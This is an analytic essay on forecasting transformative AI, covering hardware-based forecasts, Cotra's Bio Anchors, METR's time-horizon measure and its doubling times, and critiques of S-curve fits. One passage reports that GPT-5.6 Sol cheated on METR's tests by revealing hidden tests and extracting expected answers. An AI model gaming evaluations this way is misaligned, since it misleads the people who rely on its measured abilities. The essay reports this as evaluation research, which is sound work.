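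*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) likewise treated hardware and software as separate problems, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033. If affordable computers already matched a brain's computing power in 2016, as Karnofsky thought they might, then the hardware arrived years before any AI that could do most human work. That would count somewhat against the premise that software soon follows hardware.

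### Cotra's many thresholds

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, dealt with part of this problem by changing the question from when a machine could run as fast as a brain, which Moravec and Kurzweil had asked, to when somebody could afford to train one. Cotra focused on training because modern AI systems get their abilities from it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

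Scott Alexander explains Cotra's method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computing the brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount, using 2020 methods. She assumed that better algorithms would reduce this requirement over time, while cheaper chips and larger budgets would increase the computing available. The forecast date is when the available computing meets the requirement. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes it as when training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks becomes cheap enough that someone will probably do it.

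Because nobody knows the training requirement, Cotra made several estimates, called "anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. Some assumed a brain-sized network and differed in how far ahead it had to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Together they gave a probability distribution over training compute, from which she derived a probability of transformative AI for each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* puts the median requirement at 10^35 operations. The median date was in the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra brought her own forecast forward to 2040.

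A range of thresholds shows the uncertainty better than a single one, but the date still depends mostly on the growth rate. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Reaching 10^35 requires a trillion-fold increase, or 40 doublings, in effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the 40 doublings take 30 years and end in 2050, while at 12-fold a year they take 11 years and end in 2031.

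### What went wrong with the 2050s

Those two rates come from *Takeoff speeds update*. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's, had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch's data showed about 12-fold. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the rates as 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold and attributes most of the gap to algorithms. Cotra and Davidson were roughly right about spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the Epoch figure is 200 percent.

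Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70 percent a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't yet aim at a transformative system. Alexander points to later research that found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra adjusted the study's figure in the wrong direction, and it would have been far too low even without the adjustment.

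Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project" and says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But in *Takeoff speeds update*, Epoch's growth rates alone move the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the threshold about 5,000-fold, from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, which alone moves the date to 2032. The two changes together give late 2028, and Crox arrives at about 2030 by assuming some slowdown and averaging three scenarios.

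So the threshold moved the date more than the growth rates did, and the new threshold is less certain than the growth rates. Epoch can measure growth in spending and chip performance, but nobody has measured how far away full automation is. Crox set the threshold by judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, then applying Davidson's estimate of how much more computing full automation would need. He admits that the percentage is hard to ground in data.

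In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a post by the report's long-standing critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, one defender instead says that the report's date was too late mainly because it ignored AI systems speeding up AI research. Davidson's model added that effect and brought the median forward by ten years. Alexander answers that such speed-ups had barely begun to matter. That seems right for 2020 to 2025, when growth far exceeded the forecast without their help. But leaving out a feedback that starts later could still make a date in the 2050s too late.

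A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance, so she would have adjusted something else if her figure for algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replies that she had little freedom because only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter concedes that the suspicion is nearly impossible to test, but Cotra's 2022 revision is good evidence for it. She made about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, and said they came mostly from thinking and conversation rather than new events. Because the forecast can move by more than ten years in this way, it depends heavily on her judgment.

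### Whether a brain is the right yardstick

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the anchors themselves. He argued that machines would not reach intelligence by the brain's route, so the amount of computing the brain uses is a poor guide to how much they will need, and that averaging several such guesses doesn't help. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* makes a similar objection to the evolutionary estimate, because more than 90 percent of it comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose individual computations had no bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The reply compares this to an economist whose forecast includes a 10 percent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 percent chance of helpful aliens. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would stop trusting the rest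 of the forecast.

The comparison is unfair because the middle anchor may be reasonable regardless of the other anchors, but it still needs its own justification. The defender in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that human inventions seem to lag behind their natural counterparts by a similar factor in different fields, so the brain can indicate roughly what a machine will need. He calls the support for this "very small and fragile" because it consists of one eight-page document, and he would like to see more comparisons and a check that the gap was similar in 1950 or 2000. He still thinks the method, though bad, is better than the alternatives.

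Developers can also improve AI systems by letting them use more computing to work through a problem before answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* says that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier step in the series took about a hundred times as much. It credits the recent speed-up in AI progress largely to the extra computing used when answering. A commenter there replies that this method soon costs more than hiring people, so training will still matter most in the long run. If so, the threshold remains usable, but a system's training compute is no longer a full guide to what it can do.

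### Right date, different route

The dates forecast by Moravec (2030), Kurzweil (2029) and Cotra have not passed, and transformative AI has not arrived. The retrospectives can therefore compare forecast growth with measured growth, but they can compare the dates only with newer forecasts. Astral Codex Ten puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, which makes the older forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil look better than Cotra's much more careful one from 2020.

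Their reasoning has done less well than their dates. Moravec and Kurzweil counted one thing, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. In the figures that *Takeoff speeds update* takes from Epoch, this is the smallest of three sources of growth:

| Source of growth in effective compute | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| More cost-effective hardware | 1.35- to 1.6-fold | 0.4 to 0.7 |
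| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 1.6 |

Falling hardware prices account for less than a fifth of the doublings. If nothing else improved, the 40 doublings from GPT-3 to Cotra's median would take about 60 years at the faster rate and more than 90 at the slower.

Moravec's broader claim, that AI improves when researchers get more computing power, has held up well. But developers got most of the extra power by spending more money, on the kind of expensive machine that Moravec thought nobody would devote to imitating a person. He was wrong for a reason that appears in his own article, which pointed out that a big computer could train a program once and its makers could then copy the result into any number of cheaper robots. The cost of training is spread over all the copies, so AI developers don't need to wait for a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain. If an AI can do everything a person can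 by 2029, Kurzweil will have had the right year, but the progress will have come mostly from large budgets and better algorithms rather than from the cheap hardware and scanned brains he expected.

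## Counting doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who count doublings of computing power have to guess what a given amount of it will let a machine do. METR's time horizon removes part of the guesswork because it measures what AI systems can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the measure, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

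### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program scores the result.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of each task. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

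METR then runs each AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic regression, a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes people a time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left-hand side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 succeeds at 36 percent of tasks twice as long as its 50 percent horizon, and at 24 percent of tasks four times as long.

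Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential trend comes from the data rather than from an assumption built into METR's model.

A system with a two-hour horizon completes some longer tasks and fails some shorter ones, so the horizon is not the longest task a system can complete, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point describes it. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI system can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task,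 because METR wants tasks that nobody could easily split among many workers, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault.

### Several doubling times from one chart

The first five rows below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons in January 2026 on an enlarged set of tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. OpenAI makes GPT and o3, and Anthropic makes Claude.

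| AI system | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to be useful |

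METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its later figures for the first five systems differ somewhat from these.

The January update gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Later starting years give faster growth, but those estimates are based on fewer systems. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already noticed the speed-up on METR's older tasks, putting the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024, and 135 days in 2025.

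The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. That estimate fell by a fifth when METR added new tasks and repaired or dropped faulty ones. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but accepts that they measure a slightly different trend.

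Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected, because multiplying every task length by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the horizon has been growing faster than METR's line shows.

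### Dating a month and a year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. From 16 hours, the first is 3.4 doublings away and the second 7. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, and counting from that day gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 131 days | July 2027 | November 2028 |
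| 196 days | March 2028 | February 2030 |

Uncertainty about the starting level matters nearly as much as the doubling time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than the number needed to get from 16 hours to a working month. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the bottom of that interval instead of the top makes the forecast dates 16 months later. If the estimates of how long the tasks take humans were off by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by another five months.

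METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, month-long tasks are 2.1 doublings away and year-long tasks are 5.6. At that rate, counting from the date of the update, AI systems would reach month-long tasks in July 2027 and year-long tasks in July 2028. Both dates fall within the table's range, although the new chart uses different tasks.

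### Whether doublings are equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. They also estimated an ability score for each system without converting it into hours. When rescaled to fit METR's chart, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizon estimates did. METR's line may therefore be tracking a general ability score, with hours as a convenient label.

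The distinction matters because predicting when AI will complete month-long tasks requires converting ability back into hours. METR's old tasks stopped at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the conversion should stay regular beyond that. If each doubling of task length beyond a day adds twice as much difficulty as earlier doublings did, and ability keeps improving at the same pace, the horizon will take twice as long to double. But if there is another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, systems could go from day-long to month-long tasks almost at once. The known flat stretch covers 3.9 doublings, more than the 3.4 between 16 hours and a month.

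The same progress looks roughly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score and rises by about the same number of points each year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* repeats a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points is a doubling every 111 days. These are close to METR's own figures, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the rule comes from systems that METR had tested.

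Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or hitting a wall. Researchers would need a scale like a thermometer's, on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, but every available measure may stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others. He is right that "exponential" describes METR's unit as much as it describes AI. A forecaster who only wants to know when systems will reach 167 hours doesn't need equal units, provided the trend line stays straight. But it is hard to say why the line should stay straight in hours if hours are only a label for something else.

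### Why a month, and why half the time

Nothing in METR's data suggests that AI becomes transformative when it can do month-long software tasks. Even for a superhuman coder, a much narrower milestone, the AI 2027 forecasters' estimates of the required time horizon differed by a factor of 80. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job, for three reasons. The people it timed had about as much background knowledge as a new employee, and an experienced colleague would finish the same tasks faster. The tasks come from a few technical fields. They also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score.

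Horizons differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends in these fields, though the horizons themselves differed, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several factors of ten. Each factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings, or 14 months if a doubling takes 131 days. If transformative AI requires competence in most fields, its arrival date depends on the slowest of the important ones.

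Forecasters must also choose a level of reliability. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours at 50 percent reliability but only about 4 hours at 80 percent, so a forecaster who requires 80 percent must wait two more doublings for the same horizon. The gap is far larger at 99 percent. The curve fitted to GPT-5 in August 2025 puts its 99 percent horizon at about half a minute, which is 8 doublings below its 50 percent horizon, or nearly three years at 131 days per doubling. That estimate relies on extending the curve well beyond what anyone has measured. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

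Retrying a failed task helps less than a 50 percent success rate suggests, because AI systems often succeed every time or fail every time on the same task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Across all systems and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if METR's curve were right and the runs were independent. Someone therefore has to find out which tasks a system can't do.

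### Tests and real work

Naam argues that the benchmark trend badly overstates what AI systems do in practice. For research tasks that employees gave to AI agents, Naam estimates an 80 percent horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. Specialists may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which could explain some of the gap. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay any threshold by five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days each. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem because METR's doubling time would then be the wrong one for dating changes in real work.

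OpenAI's figures support this claim at one level of reliability but not at another. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these rates into METR's equation, with the logarithmic midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon was doubling every five months, which is slower than in METR's recent figures but still fast.

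The same calculation gives an 80 percent horizon that barely grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. The success curve became flatter as it rose, so agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. These 80 percent figures are rough, because they extend a curve drawn through two points to success rates well above either. OpenAI also warns that employees may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the systems improved. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow much the same trend as the 50 percent horizon, as they have on its own tests. Still, OpenAI's records give some reason to doubt that this holds at work.

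METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, links these weak results to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for success. The method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to judge. A single doubling time for all AI work would hide this difference between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that depend on judgment.

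### Whether the pace will hold

METR found that an exponential fitted the systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejects S-curves such as the one Ge and colleagues fitted, because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. The main competing forecast of faster growth is AI 2027's curve, in which doubling times steadily shrink.

In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, one commenter compared GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes with AI 2027's accelerating curve, which reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. The commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any system that year would have a horizon eight times as long. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, so the curve was off by only a few months. This doesn't confirm the curve, because METR's change of tasks contributed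 to the rise, and a single run of rapid progress can also occur on an exponential trend. In 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments for a sudden jump to an 8-hour horizon by August. When the jump didn't happen, he concluded that progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than in the past, without very large jumps.

Stronger evidence of acceleration comes from an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic's internal data, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes. METR's best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using its own AI for research. If AI does speed up AI research, that is a reason to expect doubling times to keep getting shorter. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure,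 so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

Commentators disagree about how much this shows about the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public systems alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased systems rule this out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its competitors, which a company can do even if the best systems aren't improving any faster. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up. METR, however, ruled out additional computing power as the cause.

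METR's own chart doesn't yet show doublings getting shorter. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November, or about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had calculated in January for the period since 2024. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show a slowdown either. If the pace measured at Anthropic spread to the whole field and lasted, it would halve the waits in the table of dates, and any further acceleration would shorten them further.

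### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR can only measure a system's horizon if the system fails enough of the tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the version of the task set it used until November, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. One extra success among five tasks raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, a rise from 50 to 70 percent corresponds to 1.5 doublings, so a few lucky runs or one badly designed task could shift the result by months of apparent progress.

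The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the system solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The entire forecast from 16 hours to a month lies in that unreliable range.

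Cheating made the next measurement worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had run with the same basic software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids as cheating. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests, and on another task the system extracted source code containing the expected answer.

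The Decoder reports that the resulting horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. Presumably the low figure counts them as failures and the high one as successes. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or 20 months at 131 days per doubling. GPT-5.6 Sol was behind Claude Mythos Preview on the low figure, but had already passed the one-month threshold in June 2026 on the high one. METR considers neither figure reliable and didn't think the system was far ahead of its competitors.

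Longer tasks would help, and METR's November update added some, but timing people on long tasks takes many hours of skilled work. METR's usual four attempts at a single month-long task would take 668 hours, and the average would still come from at most four people. Newsroom America describes the human times for the new tasks as estimates. A forecast of when AI will do a month's work therefore depends on someone's judgment of which tasks take a person a month.

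## Predicting from the curve alone when growth will slow

A common reply to charts like METR's is that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander finds this slogan annoying but admits it is true, because every process meets some physical or practical limit in the end.

To conclude that transformative AI is far off, a critic must also assume that growth will slow before AI reaches the threshold. This doesn't follow from the slogan that exponential growth eventually levels off. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 167 hours (a working month), and the horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every 131 days. If the horizon levels off at 100 hours, AI never reaches month-long tasks. If it levels off at 10,000 hours, AI reaches them about three days later than it would without a ceiling.

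Some critics try to estimate the limit on growth from the supply of money, electricity and chips. Others try to estimate it from the growth data alone, reasoning that a curve near its limit should already have begun to flatten.

### An S-curve through fifteen systems

The best-known attempt to predict the slowdown from the curve alone is a preprint by Ge and colleagues dated 9 February 2026. METR had tested 28 AI systems on 170 tasks and labelled 15 of the systems state of the art. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for those 15, which run from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve had three free parameters: its ceiling, its steepness and the date of its midpoint. The best fit put the midpoint, where growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve but found a midpoint far in the future, which it gave as a reason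 to rule out an early plateau.

The preprint does not give the ceiling, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks before the midpoint and xAI's Grok 4 five weeks after it. In the METR figures that tdo posted, the two models' horizons are 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. If the curve passes close to both, its ceiling is between about 3 and 3.7 hours.

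Ge and colleagues also fitted their two-part model, which multiplies base ability by trained reasoning and gives each its own S-curve. Developers introduced reasoning training with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the fit, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026.

In Ge and colleagues' explanation, base ability grew exponentially while developers could keep adding data and making models bigger, then flattened when this became too expensive. Reasoning then kept overall growth going, because new technologies often improve very fast at first. On this view, METR's exponential is implicitly a forecast that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but see no guarantee that this will continue.

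They compare the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the measured horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |

If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, the single S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

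Ge and colleagues warn against reading this as a fair comparison. They scored every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, most of their curves have more parameters than METR's, and different curves minimise different kinds of error. The two-part model with exponentials, in the last row, can reproduce METR's curve by setting the reasoning term to zero. It should therefore be able to fit at least as well, yet its error is eight times as large, which must be due to the fitting method.

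They say they want "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised squared errors in the horizon's logarithm. This choice determines how much each system influences the fitted curve.

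GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes on METR's older tasks. A curve that misses both by 20 percent is off by 0.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 27 minutes for GPT-5. Squared, these errors are 0.64 and about 750, so the miss on GPT-5 counts nearly 1,200 times as much. Predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 would be penalised less than missing GPT-5's horizon by 3 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the two 20 percent misses count equally.

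The logarithmic scale suits these data better because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. In METR's later figures, the top of the uncertainty interval is about four times the bottom for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. A ten-minute error would be very large for GPT-4 but negligible for GPT-5, yet a fit in minutes gives both errors the same weight.

Five of the 15 systems came out in 2025, within nine months of each other. When the curve is fitted to horizons measured in minutes, these five largely determine where it bends. A horizon that starts at 60 minutes and doubles every seven months reaches 146 minutes after nine months. Halfway through, it is at 94 minutes, while a straight line between the same two points would be at 103. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect a nine-minute difference, so they can't show whether growth in 2025 was exponential or had reached the nearly straight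 middle of an S-curve. The choice of scale presumably also explains why METR's own S-curve had a much later midpoint.

### The systems released afterwards

Ge and colleagues wrote that later data should decide between the forecasts. In its January update, METR had already estimated a horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 systems. That is well above the implied ceiling of 3 to 3.7 hours, but METR used a larger task set in January, which by itself raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3.6 hours. Raising the ceiling by the same factor puts it at 4.8 to 5.7 hours, a range that includes Claude Opus 4.5's horizon.

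The next systems went well past it. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, though the interval starts at 5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart three months after the preprint, has a horizon of at least 16 hours, about three times the adjusted ceiling. Astral Codex Ten gives the preprint first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The single S-curve deserves this as a forecast. But Ge and colleagues had said it was not clear that progress would plateau, and the essay doesn't mention that they disclaimed a forecast.

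The two-part model is harder to judge because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3.6 hours gives about 10 hours by that date, but Claude Mythos Preview had passed 10 hours by May, so both the exponential and the two-part model were too low. After July, the two-part model allows roughly one more doubling, to about 20 hours. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful systems available in November 2026 could do 30- to 40-hour tasks. That estimate comes from converting Anthropic's capability index into hours, not from timed tasks. An overshoot of less than a factor of two is also within METR's usual uncertainty. The two-part model looks wrong, but the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the single S-curve.

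The speed-up that METR found inside Anthropic also counts against a slowdown since mid-2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the index covers a single company and consists of test scores. Outsiders also can't check the redacted evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called it proprietary and potentially useful to competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

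Ge and colleagues were right that the forecasts are fragile, although their S-curve failed. Their two-part model and METR's exponential nearly coincide until July 2026. Over the following years, their model flattens while METR's keeps doubling, and the data available in February were not enough to show which was right.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Comparing two logistic curves that both start at 1 shows the difficulty. The first has a ceiling of 100 and at first doubles once per period. The second has a ceiling of 1,000, and its early doublings take 5 percent longer.

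| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 24 | 26 |
| 6 | 39 | 50 |
| 8 | 72 | 164 |
| 10 | 91 | 424 |

For the first four periods, the curves are never more than about 4 percent apart. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 10 percent couldn't tell them apart even after five periods, when the first curve has covered almost a quarter of its range. If the threshold is 200, the second curve crosses it after 8.4 periods and the first never does. The second curve's slightly slower early growth hides the effect of its higher ceiling. The same problem arises in a fitting program, because it estimates the growth rate and the ceiling together, and an error in one can offset an error in the other.

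Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how uncertain such fits are by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. According to Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, they found, for example, that if the data cover about half the fitted curve and each point is accurate to about 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is accurate to 20 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is encouraging for someone who already knows that growth is logistic and has accurate data from at least half the curve.

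METR's data don't meet these conditions. The interval for GPT-5 runs from roughly half the estimate to more than twice it. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The other condition, that the data cover half the curve, is circular because it depends on where the ceiling is. By the single S-curve's estimate of the ceiling, the 2025 systems were already past halfway. If the true ceiling were 100 times as high, they would be near the bottom.

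Modis also found that every fitting program tends to set the ceiling too low, because it flattens the curve as early and as low as the data allow. Noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He considers this ordinary bad luck, since it is within the expected error. Revisions to old data are another problem. When he updated a curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of the earlier figures had changed by up to 80 percent.

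Modis, who has fitted S-curves professionally and still believes in them, says that besides a good fit there should be something that multiplies, competition for a limited resource, and a niche of finite size. For a new product, the niche is the number of people who might buy it. No one has identified the equivalent niche for time horizons.

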